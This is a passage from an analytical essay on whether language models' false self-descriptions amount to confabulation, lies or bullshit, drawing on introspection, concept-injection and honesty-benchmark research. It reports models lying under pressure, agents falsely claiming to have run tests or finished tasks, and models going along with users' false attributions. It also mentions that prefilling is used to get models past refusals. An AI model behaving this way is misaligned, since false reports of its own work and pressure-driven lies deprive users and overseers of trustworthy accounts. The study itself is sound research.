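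A model that names the wrong attribute as decisive has better grounds for its claim, because the attribute it names often did affect the choice. The model is also much more likely to be right when one attribute clearly outweighs the rest. If safety and efficacy mattered almost equally and the model names the wrong one, that looks more like a misjudgment than a confabulation. In the jigsaw case, by contrast, the instruction that Opus named had no measurable effect on its answer.

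### Verdict on false forecasts

A false forecast is usually supported by some evidence, of a kind that would support a forecast about any AI assistant. If any supporting evidence is enough, most false forecasts are not ill-grounded, but they do badly on stricter readings of the term. Forecasts made from a description alone hardly track behaviour, and researchers have found no sign that a model's own tendencies shape them more than other models' tendencies do. Forecasts made when the model can see the exact questions track behaviour weakly. They are about as well grounded as a remark about AI agents in general, though phrasing them in the first person makes them sound better grounded.

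Models' forecasts of their own behaviour are least defensible when they are flattering. If a model predicts that it would almost never misuse a tool, but gives a higher rate for AI agents in general, the higher rate is the better guide to its own behaviour. A developer who can't measure the behaviour directly would do better to ask the model about AI agents in general, or to measure a similar model.

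## Whether models believe what they say and whether they intend to deceive

An ill-grounded self-description could be a lie, a guess or a line in a story rather than a confabulation, because confabulators are sincere. For Hirstein, this means that they make a claim and believe it, while Coltheart and Turner require only that they do not intend to deceive. Henry, who said he had been married for four months, seems to have met all of these conditions. Whether a language model can meet any of them is disputed.

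### Does a model claim anything?

Claiming something takes more than producing a sentence. Someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone has claimed nothing about Chad, and neither have ants that happen to trace the words in sand. Williams and Bayne (2024) use examples like these in *Chatting with Bots* when they ask whether chatbots can make assertions, the philosophers' term for claims or statements.

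They give three reasons for thinking so. Developers train chatbots to be informative, and people use them because they often are, so stating truths is arguably part of what a chatbot's output is for. Chatbots also seem to do different things with language, such as asking a question, issuing a warning or writing a story, and users mind a false sentence more in an answer than in a story. Finally, much like a person who has asserted something, a chatbot can give reasons for a statement, defend it when challenged, and take it back when it turns out to be unsupported.

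Critics object that chatbots do not understand their words, have no beliefs or intentions, do not keep track of what their listeners think, and stand outside the norms that govern assertion. Some of these objections set a high standard. On Grice's account, for example, a speaker must intend the listener to form a belief, to recognise this intention, and to form the belief partly because of that recognition. Butlin and Viebahn argue that something can make assertions only if losing people's trust is bad for it. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting bad readings, which recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to criticism but asserts nothing, because losing trust is not bad for it. They think current chatbots are in the same position.

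Williams and Bayne accept part of the case for and part of the case against the view that chatbots make assertions. If a toddler is asked what she did today and says "zoo!", it is unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She partly understands the word and may have only a limited grasp of what her listener knows. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and think that chatbots do it too. A thermometer's readings are not proto-assertions, because it can't defend them or switch to telling a story.

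They reject two other compromises. The first is that a chatbot speaks for somebody else, as a girl does when her father sends her to buy flour. They object that usually nobody has decided what the chatbot should say. The second is that a conversation with a chatbot is a game of make-believe, which they reject because it leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator.

Part of this dispute is about the word "assertion". *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) imagines an enthusiast who grants that assertion requires intentions and that language models have none, so they produce only "quasi-assertions". That alone would not show that models communicate in a fundamentally different way from people. Hirstein's first condition is also easier to meet than Grice's, since it covers drawing and pointing. If a patient makes a claim by pointing to a piece of fabric, a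 chatbot's fluent answer is probably a claim too.

The argument that chatbots' output is meant to be true is weaker when they talk about themselves. The people who train a model can easily check its answer about the capital of Chad, but when it says it added two numbers by carrying the 1, they can rarely check whether it did. Training has therefore probably rewarded explanations that sound right, whether or not they are true of the model.

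### The model or a character?

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) gives another reason to doubt that the model itself claims anything. It describes the model, together with the software that picks each token, as a simulator, and the speaker in a conversation as a character the simulator produces. On this view, it is wrong to attribute beliefs or goals to a chatbot, although a convincingly played character can appear to have them.

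An actor who plays Henry and says he has been married for four months is not confabulating. If a chatbot is always playing a part, perhaps it never confabulates either. But an actor can step out of the part and talk about his own life. The paper says that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down", so there is no other speaker behind the character, and if anyone is making the claim, it is the character.

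This creates a further problem, because a fictional character's past is whatever the author makes it. If the Assistant were fictional in this way, its claim to have taught in Lyon would be true in the fiction as soon as the model wrote it. But the Assistant is also supposed to be a real computer program that a real person relies on. When it says that it ran the tests on some code, the user wants to know whether the tests ran. The paper acknowledges that when a chatbot can send emails or use other tools, the difference between pretending to act and acting starts to look "a little moot". So does the difference between pretending to report what it has done and actually reporting it.

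### What belief would require

Part of Hirstein's evidence that confabulating patients believe their claims is how they acted. For example, paralysed patients chose the task that needed two hands. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that philosophers have no generally accepted theory of belief and that attributing beliefs to AI systems is controversial. The three common approaches to attributing beliefs rely on different evidence.

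Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and think as if it were true. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes a narrow version of this view from a wide one, which also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences. On the wide version, it may be impossible to show that a model believes anything without first showing that it is conscious. On the narrow version, the evidence for belief is consistent behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that believes Paris is the capital of France. The model will say so when asked and will also name Paris as the destination when someone wants directions to the capital.

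Some false self-descriptions fail this test. When the model claimed to have secretly chosen a number, it named different numbers in identical runs, so it had no settled disposition to name any one of them and no belief about which it had chosen. The invented childhoods in Chen's experiments do little better, since one sentence of instructions almost eliminated them. A person who believed she had grown up in a working-class family would not stop saying so because someone told her she had no past.

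Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 is a better candidate for a belief. It matches the way people usually explain addition, so Haiku would probably repeat it in any conversation. The household agent that Dixit and colleagues studied acted on its false notes about a tomato. This is closer to what the paralysed patients did, although the agent reread the notes before each attempt and a patient needs no reminder.

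Representationalists look for an internal state that stands for what the model believes. Williams and Bayne cite Marks and Tegmark, who found that patterns in the activations of two LLaMA models tracked whether a statement was true. When Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false, which shows that the patterns influenced what the models did.

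But a representation is not necessarily a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a false belief is defective, because beliefs are supposed to be true. A map of an imaginary island represents coastlines and hills, but the map is not defective just because the island doesn't exist. An internal state of a language model might be more like that map than like a belief.

Researchers could apply the same technique to self-descriptions by checking whether a model's activations represent "I carried the 1" as true or false. The claim looks like a sincere error if they represent it as true, and more like a lie if the model makes it even though they represent it as false.

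*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes interpretationists as thinking that we talk about beliefs and desires in order to explain behaviour, so the details of internal states are not directly relevant. Supposing that Haiku believes it carries the 1 lets us predict that it will repeat the claim, defend it and teach the method to a child. But we can predict this just as well by supposing that Haiku writes what people usually write about sums. The belief would explain something extra only if Haiku's account of itself differed from what people ordinarily say.

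*AI Wellbeing* concludes that almost all the theories it considers allow language agents (AI systems built around language models) to have beliefs. Even if this is right, a particular self-description need not express a belief, since people also have beliefs and still say things they don't believe. *Are language models rational?* includes the argument that models have beliefs because they seem to know things, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief. This argument can't show that a model believes a false self-description, because nobody can know something false.

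Williams and Bayne suggest that belief comes in degrees and that models may have states with some of the features of belief. If so, the claim about carrying the 1 is probably closer to a full belief than the claim about the secret number.

### A condition that a timetable can meet

Coltheart and Turner avoid the question of belief by requiring only that the speaker does not intend to deceive. Anything without intentions meets this condition trivially. For example, a toy that answers every question with a random "yes" or "no" has no intent to deceive, and because it also answers instead of saying "I don't know", it comes close to meeting the whole definition. Coltheart and Turner were writing about people, who can generally lie, and in people the condition is informative because it separates confabulating from lying.

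One reply is that a speaker is sincere only if it is able to deceive and is not doing so. This would exclude the timetable and the toy. It also fits the philosopher Bernard Williams's remark, quoted by Williams and Bayne, that our concept of assertion involves "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". A machine that can't make this decision asserts only in an "impoverished sense".

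A speaker can be sincere without being able to deceive. Suppose brain damage leaves a patient unable to plan a deception, but he still tells false stories about his past and believes them. It would be strange to say he can't be confabulating because he can no longer lie. His belief is enough to make him sincere. The ability to deceive is more useful as evidence when we are unsure what a speaker believes. If a speaker sometimes says things it does not believe, and shows no sign of doing so now, we have some reason to think it is sincere.

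The ability to lie also has to extend to the subject in question. A child who can lie about eating a biscuit has no truth to hide about her blood type if she doesn't know it. Similarly, a model might be able to lie about the poverty rate but have nothing to hide about how it adds numbers, because it has no information about that. One could test this by asking a model to mislead somebody about its method of addition. If it stopped describing carrying and invented another method, this would suggest that it treats carrying as the true answer. The test would not be conclusive, because the model might only have recognised that carrying is the usual answer.

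### Measuring when a model contradicts itself under pressure

This reply helps only if language models can deceive. Ren and colleagues built a benchmark called MASK to measure how often they do. They define a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes and that the speaker intends the listener to accept as true. A model that says something false because it has the facts wrong is inaccurate but has not lied.

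Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples has a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false, such as a request for a press statement in which a false figure would be convenient. Separately, the researchers ask the model about the same fact three times without pressure. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions to check that the belief is consistent. A second language model identifies the answer in each reply, and a program compares the answers. If the answers given without pressure are inconsistent, the researchers record that the model has no belief and do not count its answer under pressure as a lie.

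The reported lie rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. These were leading models in early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more often accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Larger models also answered the neutral questions more consistently, which suggests it makes more sense to attribute beliefs to them than to smaller ones.

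The benchmark is better at detecting contradiction than intent. Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into the scenarios but did not check for it separately. In some scenarios, a system prompt gives the model a role. A press officer who knowingly gives reporters a false figure is lying, even if it is part of her job, while an actor who reads the same line is not. A model that treated a scenario as fiction would be closer to the actor, although the researchers tried to avoid obviously fictional settings.

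Ren and colleagues tested their labels by asking GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, in a way meant to take it out of its role. Excluding evasive replies, its answers matched the labels 83.6% of the time. This supports the claim that the statements contradicted what the model would otherwise say. It is weaker evidence of intent, because the model's answer was itself a self-description. GPT-4o could have reread its statement, recognised that it was false and called it a lie without access to why it had made the statement.

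Even with these limits, the results make the condition about intent less trivial for language models than for timetables. Unlike a timetable, many models give one answer consistently when nothing is at stake and a different one when the situation rewards it.

### Which false self-descriptions look like lies?

MASK mainly tests statements about the world, but one part is closer to self-description. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of example in the benchmark, one of which tests whether a model "doubles down" on a falsehood it has already told. This behavior can look like Henry's secondary confabulation about adopting his children. But Henry seems to have believed his first claim, while a model in this part of MASK may already have contradicted its neutral answer.

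The same method could test claims about a model's own actions. Suppose a coding agent tells an impatient client that it ran every test, but consistently says that it ran none when a colleague neutrally asks what it ran. Its claim to the client would look like a lie. If it told both the client and the colleague that it had run the tests, but the log contained no test runs, the error would look more sincere. The false claims of completed tasks that Halstead and Westover found in o3-mini may be like the first case.

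For some other false self-descriptions, the evidence suggests that models did not intend to deceive. Blandfort and Pawar found no sign that models were hiding better forecasts, and Chen found no sign that a model planned to lie when it invented pasts for itself.

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, looked for signs of deception inside a model while it described itself. They studied whether models say they are conscious. Nobody knows whether such statements are true, so they can't simply be counted as false self-descriptions, but the method could work for other claims.

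The researchers told seven models to focus on their own focusing and then asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported an experience in 66% of trials, and the other six did so in at least 96%. After comparison prompts, such as one about the history of Rome, six of the models almost never reported one, but Claude 4 Opus did so in every trial when asked without any preparation.

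They then adjusted features linked to deception and role-play in another model, Llama 3.3 70B, including one labelled "Acts of deception and dishonesty". The model said it was conscious in 96% of trials with these features turned down and in 16% with them turned up. If the model had been acting conscious to please the user, turning the features down would be expected to make such claims less frequent. Berg and colleagues suggest that models may instead be role-playing when they deny being conscious.

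To test whether the features relate to honesty in general, the researchers made the same changes while the model answered 817 questions designed to catch common misconceptions. It scored 0.44 for truthfulness with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up. This links the features to accuracy, but the gap alone does not show that turning them down made the model more truthful than usual, because turning them up may have caused the whole difference.

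The 96% figure is also hard to treat as evidence of belief. After the comparison prompts, Llama never claimed to be conscious, even with the deception features turned down. Berg and colleagues use this to argue that turning the features down had not merely switched off a trained habit of denial. But if the model had a settled belief that it was conscious, and was no longer hiding it, we would expect it to say so after any of the prompts. The result fits a belief only if that belief was about a temporary state that the focusing prompt had produced.

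Berg and colleagues also consider the possibility that a model imitates human writing about inner experience without internally representing this as role-play. In that case, the deception features might not be involved. A confabulated self-description could likewise lack good grounds without showing any internal sign of deceit. Activity in deception features might therefore help identify lies, but its absence can't show whether a model is reporting accurately, confabulating or imitating.

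They doubt that "generic confabulation" explains their results, partly because models from different companies described the state in similar words. The average similarity between descriptions was 0.657 after the focusing prompt and between 0.587 and 0.628 in the comparison conditions. But people's confabulations can also be similar when people draw on the same common sense, as Nisbett and Wilson's participants seemed to. The models' descriptions may be similar for a related reason, since different companies' training text probably overlaps heavily.

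### "Bullshit" as a rival label

In a 2024 paper, Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that ChatGPT produces bullshit, in the sense the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced, rather than lies or hallucinations. Bullshitters, unlike liars, need not misrepresent the facts or their own beliefs. In a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, Frankfurt says that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise". For example, an estate agent who calls every flat "bright and quiet" without looking at it passes off sales talk as description, even though some of the flats may be bright and quiet.

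As Wyatt explains in *Output first*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater define bullshit as any utterance from a speaker who is indifferent to whether it is true. It is hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, and soft bullshit otherwise. The three argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because it is designed to write convincing text and, if it has no intentions, does not intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they argue, it intends to seem like an ordinary speaker, which would make the bullshit hard.

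The traveller with the misprinted timetable is sincerely mistaken. He wants to get the time right and would correct himself if he saw the correct timetable. The estate agent is indifferent to the truth and would go on calling the flat quiet after hearing the trains. Hirstein's definition excludes the estate agent, who has no belief about the flat, and includes Henry, who apparently believed what he said.

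Wyatt presents Gunkel and Coghlan's three objections to calling what language models write bullshit. First, developers train some models to be correct, and these models appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Second, human bullshitters could care about the truth but don't, while it is doubtful that a language model could care about anything. Third, the label covers everything a model writes, including its accurate and useful answers. Wyatt contrasts a list of five articles that ChatGPT invented, which most people would call bullshit, with a report from Claude that found real flaws in a draft paper, which most would not.

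The point about training is less convincing for self-descriptions. A model may track the truth about geography and still give the same explanation of its arithmetic whatever method it used. The doubt about whether models can care raises the same problem as the condition about intent. If "indifferent" only means "not concerned with the truth", a stone is indifferent too. If it means that the process behind a statement does not respond to whether the statement is true, it largely repeats the requirement that the statement be ill-grounded.

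Wyatt proposes to judge the output instead. On this account, a statement offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. Oddly, this makes Haiku's explanation of 36 plus 59 bullshit to a researcher who wants to know how the model adds, but not to a child who wants to learn how to add. Wyatt's test also can't separate lies from honest errors, since a misprinted departure time and a deliberately false one may be equally useless to a traveller.

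Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, argue that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit when they get facts wrong, and that these metaphors do not help us understand the mistakes. They are discussing factual errors, and often a user only needs to know that the answer is wrong. When a model describes itself falsely, the user also needs to know whether the model would contradict that description in other circumstances. If it would, asking again without the pressure may produce the right answer; otherwise, the model will probably repeat the error.

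### With and without the belief condition

If belief requires consciousness, nobody can currently show that a model's false self-description is a confabulation. If belief requires only consistent answers when there is no pressure, as in MASK, Haiku's account of how it adds probably qualifies. So do some false forecasts, such as Llama-3.3-70B's prediction that it would never give in to pushback in any subject, if the model gives the same forecast when asked in other ways. Claims about the secret number do not qualify, and invented childhoods qualify only if the model keeps to them when the prompt changes.

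Accepted misattributions are also doubtful, since the models in Wu's experiments may only have been agreeing with the user.

If we drop belief and require only that the speaker does not intend to deceive, all of these cases count as confabulation unless there is evidence of a lie. But so does the toy that gives random answers. Requiring that the speaker be able to deceive about the subject would exclude the toy, but it would also exclude a patient who has lost the ability to lie. Dropping belief would also make confabulation very hard to distinguish from soft bullshit, since both would be ill-grounded statements made without any intention to mislead.

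## Whether models fail to notice the fault, and whether they should

A person who believes an ill-grounded claim meets only half of Hirstein's definition of confabulation. They must also be confident of the claim and not know that it is ill-grounded, although they should know. In patients these conditions occur together, because the checking failure Hirstein describes also prevents doubt. In language models one condition can hold without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

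To notice that "I carried the 1" is ill-grounded, a model would need to compare the claim with the computation it describes. Comparing it with what people usually say about sums would not help, because the claim would match. Comparing it with the rest of the conversation would help only if the model had written out its working. Anyone with the transcript could make those two comparisons, so a model that makes only those is rereading. It is monitoring itself if it also uses information that isn't in the transcript, such as a trace of what it was about to say.

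### Choice blindness and rereading

Participants in Wu's choice-blindness study of March 2026 could not reread the answer they had chosen when they were asked for their reasons, because the page showed only the swapped answer. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer with the planet Venus, then defended a swapped answer that called Lucifer a planet, describing it as "specific and accurate".

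Even in people, a missing objection is weak evidence that someone does not know their account is ill-grounded. Some participants who did not object gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen. Altogether, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, including nine who never objected during the task but described the swaps afterwards.

The language models had an easier task, because their first answer stayed in the context. Nine of the 15 accepted at most 1.5% of the misattributions, though the worst accepted 33%. Some relied on the reasons they had given to help them catch the misattributions. When the first answer was only a label, such as "B", DeepSeek-R1 went from catching nearly every misattribution to accepting about half. Three other models also became significantly worse, and one improved.

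Wu concludes that some models match a new claim against the wording of their earlier reasoning, while others reread the two answers. But when Wu told DeepSeek-R1 that it had preferred A, the model's own answer, "B", was still in the context and showed that the attribution was false. Either the model did not use this evidence, or it used it and went along with the user anyway. Models do go along with users. When Wu openly urged them to reconsider, the median model gave way in 91.4% of trials.

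Even a perfect score would not show self-monitoring, since a different model given the same transcript could object just as well. To test for self-monitoring, a researcher has to alter the transcript so that rereading it gives the wrong answer.

### Disowning a word, or explaining it

Users can easily tamper with the Assistant's reply by writing the beginning of it themselves, which is called prefilling. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used prefilling in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled the reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When Lindsey asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say that, the models typically answered that it was an accident.

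A model could reach this answer by judging that "bread" does not suit the sentence, without using any record of what it had intended. To test for this, Lindsey used concept injection, in which the researcher records a model's activations just before it talks about bread, subtracts its average activations for other words, and adds the resulting pattern to its activations at another moment. When Lindsey injected the bread pattern while Claude Opus 4.1 was processing the sentence, before the forced word, the model disowned the word less often. Injecting the pattern after the forced word had no similar effect, and patterns for unrelated words had less effect than the bread pattern. The transcript up to the model's answer was the same in every condition, so the answer must have depended on the model's earlier internal state.

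This is the right kind of check, because it compares a claim about an intention with a trace of that intention. The bread pattern Lindsey planted was false evidence, so the check gave the wrong result, but the claim to have meant "bread" did have some grounds. The people who disowned an arm after hypnosis were in a similar position, since they relied on a suggestion they could not remember.

The model then explained why bread had come to mind, although the real reason was that an experimenter had put it there. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a plausible explanation of this kind, which the model asserted confidently, and a bizarre one, from which it retreated. Both were equally baseless, so the model was apparently checking whether its explanation sounded reasonable, not whether it was true. A split-brain patient's remark about cleaning out the chicken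 shed would pass the same check.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) studied how another model, Llama-3.1-70B, makes this kind of comparison. They gave it open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting." The model tends to settle on a topic before writing the first word. They also told it to report, after answering, whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer.

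As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token, and later tokens draw on them. After the model wrote about a food of its own choosing, the researchers replaced the stored results for the open request with those for "Describe haggis". The stored intention no longer matched the answer, and the model wrongly reported that its answer had been prefilled. The researchers produced this error in all eight subject areas they tried.

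They could also stop the model from detecting a real prefill. When they forced the answer to begin with haggis, the model normally noticed, and in the five subject areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection, it gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. After they replaced the stored results with ones that matched the prefill, the probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. This worked even when they replaced the results after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. The model seems to compare the stored results with the answer only when it has to give that verdict.

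Llama also reacts to foreign text in a way that does not affect its verdict. It concentrates its next-token probabilities on a few options when it reads its own writing and spreads them more widely when a prefill departs from its plan. Asvin G. and Lindsey split their replacement into the part that involved the model's internal measures of surprise and the rest. The surprise part alone did not change the verdict, while the rest had the full effect. Wu's participants were in a comparable state when they gave reasons that fitted their original choice without saying that anyone had swapped it.

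A model may therefore be able to notice a fault but fail to, because nothing prompts it to check. That could explain why Qwen2.5-72B apologised for the word "rowboat" after researchers secretly put it into the model's answer, though nobody has tested whether Qwen has the same mechanism.

### Noticing an injected thought

In Lindsey's best-known experiment, the prompt told models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. The production models Lindsey tested raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

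A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept, because otherwise it could have worked out that something was wrong from its own unprompted writing about, say, amphitheatres. In one such reply, the model denied detecting anything, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then noticed that this was odd. In another failure, Lindsey injected the concept of the ocean, and the model denied any injection and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

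Lindsey sets four requirements for introspective awareness. A model's description of its state must be accurate, it must depend causally on that state, and the influence must not pass through text the model has already written. The model must also represent that it is in that state, not only put the state into words. A model pushed towards the word "love" might complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without representing anything about itself. Lindsey asked a yes-or-no question partly to guard against this, but acknowledges that the experiments do not directly demonstrate such a representation.

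In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Even without "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts.

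They conclude that the models can tell that something unusual has happened but invent what it was, and they compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. Their controls cast some doubt on the first part of that conclusion. At many layers, the models were as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that they had. At one of the better settings, Qwen agreed in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It agreed to the real question more often than to either of these, so some of its reports probably did depend on the injection.

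Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models report injected thoughts only when their activations have been altered. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. The models may have done this because they had no better answer available, so the researchers then let them choose between tampering with the text, tampering with their activations, and no tampering. The models still could not reliably tell the two kinds of tampering apart.

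Singh and colleagues conclude that these experiments fail to establish introspection, not that models lack it. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity grew too large would also detect many injections, without representing the model's state as a state of the model.

A mechanism that detects anomalies could be useful without any concept of what it detects, as a smoke alarm is. The larger problem for confabulation is that even a very reliable mechanism would miss a false explanation produced by the model's normal processing. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and then falsely says that it carried the 1, it has both added and explained the sum as it normally does, so the mechanism would find nothing anomalous.

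### When the signal does not reach the answer

*Emergent Introspective Awareness* and its replications mostly counted what models said, but a model can deny that a concept was injected while its activations carry evidence that one was. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during the first turn of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking about it. The model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. But when they decoded the model's activations a few layers before the output, the probability of "yes" was much higher after an injection, and could approach 100%, before dropping sharply in the final layers.

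Adding a document that explained how a model might have access to its earlier states raised the probability of "yes" after an injection to 39.9%, compared with 0.8% without an injection. The same document reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so such documents do not make models more honest in general. Injections also shifted Qwen's answers to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points, so some of the effect may be general uncertainty.

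Whether Qwen "does not know" that its denial is ill-grounded depends on what counts as knowing. Qwen still contains the information that conflicts with its denial, so the denial is closer to that of Hirstein's self-deceived doctor than to a confabulating patient's, although there is no sign that Qwen has a motive. But information that can't affect what a speaker says or does is hardly knowledge. Qwen's information is an intermediate case, because changing the prompt was enough to bring some of it into the answer.

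The fourth condition is easier to satisfy for false accounts of method. No experiment described here has found a signal in a model that its account of how it did a sum is wrong. A model that lacks such a signal, and has not inferred the error some other way, does not know that its account is ill-grounded. A pocket calculator also lacks this knowledge, so the fourth condition rules out little without the fifth, that the speaker should know.

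### Whether a model without a monitor can malfunction

Hirstein uses "should" in a functional sense, as when we say that a working car should move. Murray and Finocchiaro object that this makes confabulation dysfunctional by definition. Applying the definition to language models raises an earlier difficulty, because a thing can malfunction only if it has a function to fail at. A bicycle that does not move under its own power is not broken, because that is not its function.

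Before post-training, language models seem to have no working detector for their own internal states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that the base version of Gemma3-27B claimed to detect an injected thought in 42.3% of trials without one, and about as often in trials with one, so its answers carried no information about whether a thought had been injected. The answers were ill-grounded, but they did not result from the breakdown of a working detector.

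The researchers tested saved versions of another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, and found that the ability appeared only after preference training, a stage of post-training in which developers show a model pairs of replies and train it to favour the better one. Training on good replies alone did not produce it. In the finished Gemma model, they traced a two-stage mechanism. Features in later layers make the model answer "no" by default, and features in earlier layers, which respond to many kinds of injected pattern, can switch them off.

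Gemma strongly defaults to answering "no." At one injection strength, it detected 10.8% of injections and raised no false alarms. Removing an internal direction involved in refusing requests raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. The researchers suggest that training a model to deny having thoughts also suppresses correct reports of injections.

A post-trained model therefore has a mechanism that can fail, but missing an injection is not necessarily a malfunction. Nobody injects concepts into models during ordinary training, and Lindsey thinks the ability to detect them must have developed for some other purpose. Disowning prefilled words has a more obvious use. People use prefills to get models to do things they would otherwise refuse, and a model that can recognise words it did not intend is harder to manipulate. If such a model claims a foreign word as its own when nobody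 has planted evidence, it has arguably failed at one of its functions. Nothing comparable is known for a model's explanation of how it added two numbers.

By the functional standard, a model that accepts a third of the misattributions is more plausibly malfunctioning than the people who missed swaps in Wu's choice blindness study. People missed most of the swaps, so missing one is normal for a healthy person in those conditions and hardly a malfunction. Most of the models caught nearly every misattribution, and all of them had the evidence available. Any chatbot has to keep track of a conversation to be useful, so failing to do so can count as a malfunction even though the models came from eight providers and one company's model is not broken just because another's does better.

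### Norms from a developer's specification

A written specification could supply a norm where a model's training history does not. Suppose a developer states in a published document that its model should have calibrated honesty, expressing no more confidence than its evidence supports, including when it describes itself. A model that flatly states that it carried the 1 would then fall short of its design, whether or not it has ever had a monitor, just as a car built without the brakes its design calls for is defective even though no part of it has broken down.

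This keeps Hirstein's functional sense of "should" without blaming the model. But if two identical models gave the same false account, only the one whose developer had published such a document would be confabulating. The document would also regulate what the model says, whereas Hirstein's condition concerns what it should know. A model could comply by hedging all its self-descriptions, without being able to tell good ones from bad ones.

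Another defense of the fifth condition, which requires neither a monitor nor a specification, is that a model can have general evidence against its own claim. Its training text may include research showing that models often misdescribe how they do arithmetic. If it can explain that research when asked about language models but still answers "I carried the 1" when asked about its own sum, it has failed to apply information it has. The stocking shoppers made a similar mistake by not looking at the pairs again.

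By this standard, the verdict depends on the model. A model trained only on text written before the research existed has no such evidence, so it is no more at fault for its claim about carrying than a shopper is for not knowing about position effects. The standard is also less demanding than Hirstein's, because the model should doubt its account but need not be able to tell by introspection that this particular account is false.

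### Three signs of confidence that can disagree

Hirstein's last condition is that the speaker is confident. A patient's calm "yep" to "Are you sure?" is reasonable evidence of this. A language model's confidence is harder to judge, because the confidence it states, the probabilities it gives to tokens, and the hedges it learned in training can each suggest a different level.

Stated confidence in a self-description can be badly wrong, as when Claude Opus 4.7 put the chance that its code would call a common built-in function at 92% and then called one in only one of five attempts. Zeng and colleagues scored such forecasts with the formula

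score = 1 − (*stated probability* − *actual rate*)²

so Opus scored 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)², or about 0.48. An answer of 50%, which expresses no view either way, would have scored 0.91.

The format of the answer can also leave out doubt that the model expressed in its reasoning, so that the model seems more certain than it did there. In another test, Zeng and colleagues asked Opus whether its code would start using explicit loops if the prompt told it to introduce three variables named for_, while_ and range_. Opus reasoned that it would "probably" keep using the function max() and so would not need loops, but its final answer was simply "No". Its code used loops in two of five attempts without the instruction and in all five with it.

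A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. If a model's accounts of its choices are right 60% of the time and it attaches "60% sure" to every one, it is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones are wrong. To notice a fault in a particular claim, a model has to do better than always stating its average accuracy.

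Token probabilities look more objective, since they don't depend on how the model presents them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* notes that larger models' probabilities match their accuracy fairly well on factual questions when the answer options are suitably presented. They are harder to interpret when a model writes freely about itself. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the median entropy of Llama-3.1-70B's next-token probabilities was 0.02 when it was writing its own chat replies and 1.74 when it was reading web text. Entropy is 0.02 when, for example, one token has a probability of about 99.7% and a single alternative has the rest.

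The model therefore gave most tokens in its replies a probability close to 1, whatever the replies were about. These probabilities are only for which word comes next, so a model that always explains addition by carrying could give "carried" a probability close to 1 whether the explanation was true or false. The study that used low entropy as a sign of confident confabulation in trivia answers may partly have measured how predictable the model's style was.

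A separate mechanism may also produce confidence without the information to justify it. Lindsey describes a model that appeared to use one process to recognise whether it knew about a person or thing and another to retrieve the facts. If the first process is triggered but the second retrieves nothing, the model may answer as though it knew. Hirstein explains the split-brain patients' confident wrong answers in a similar way.

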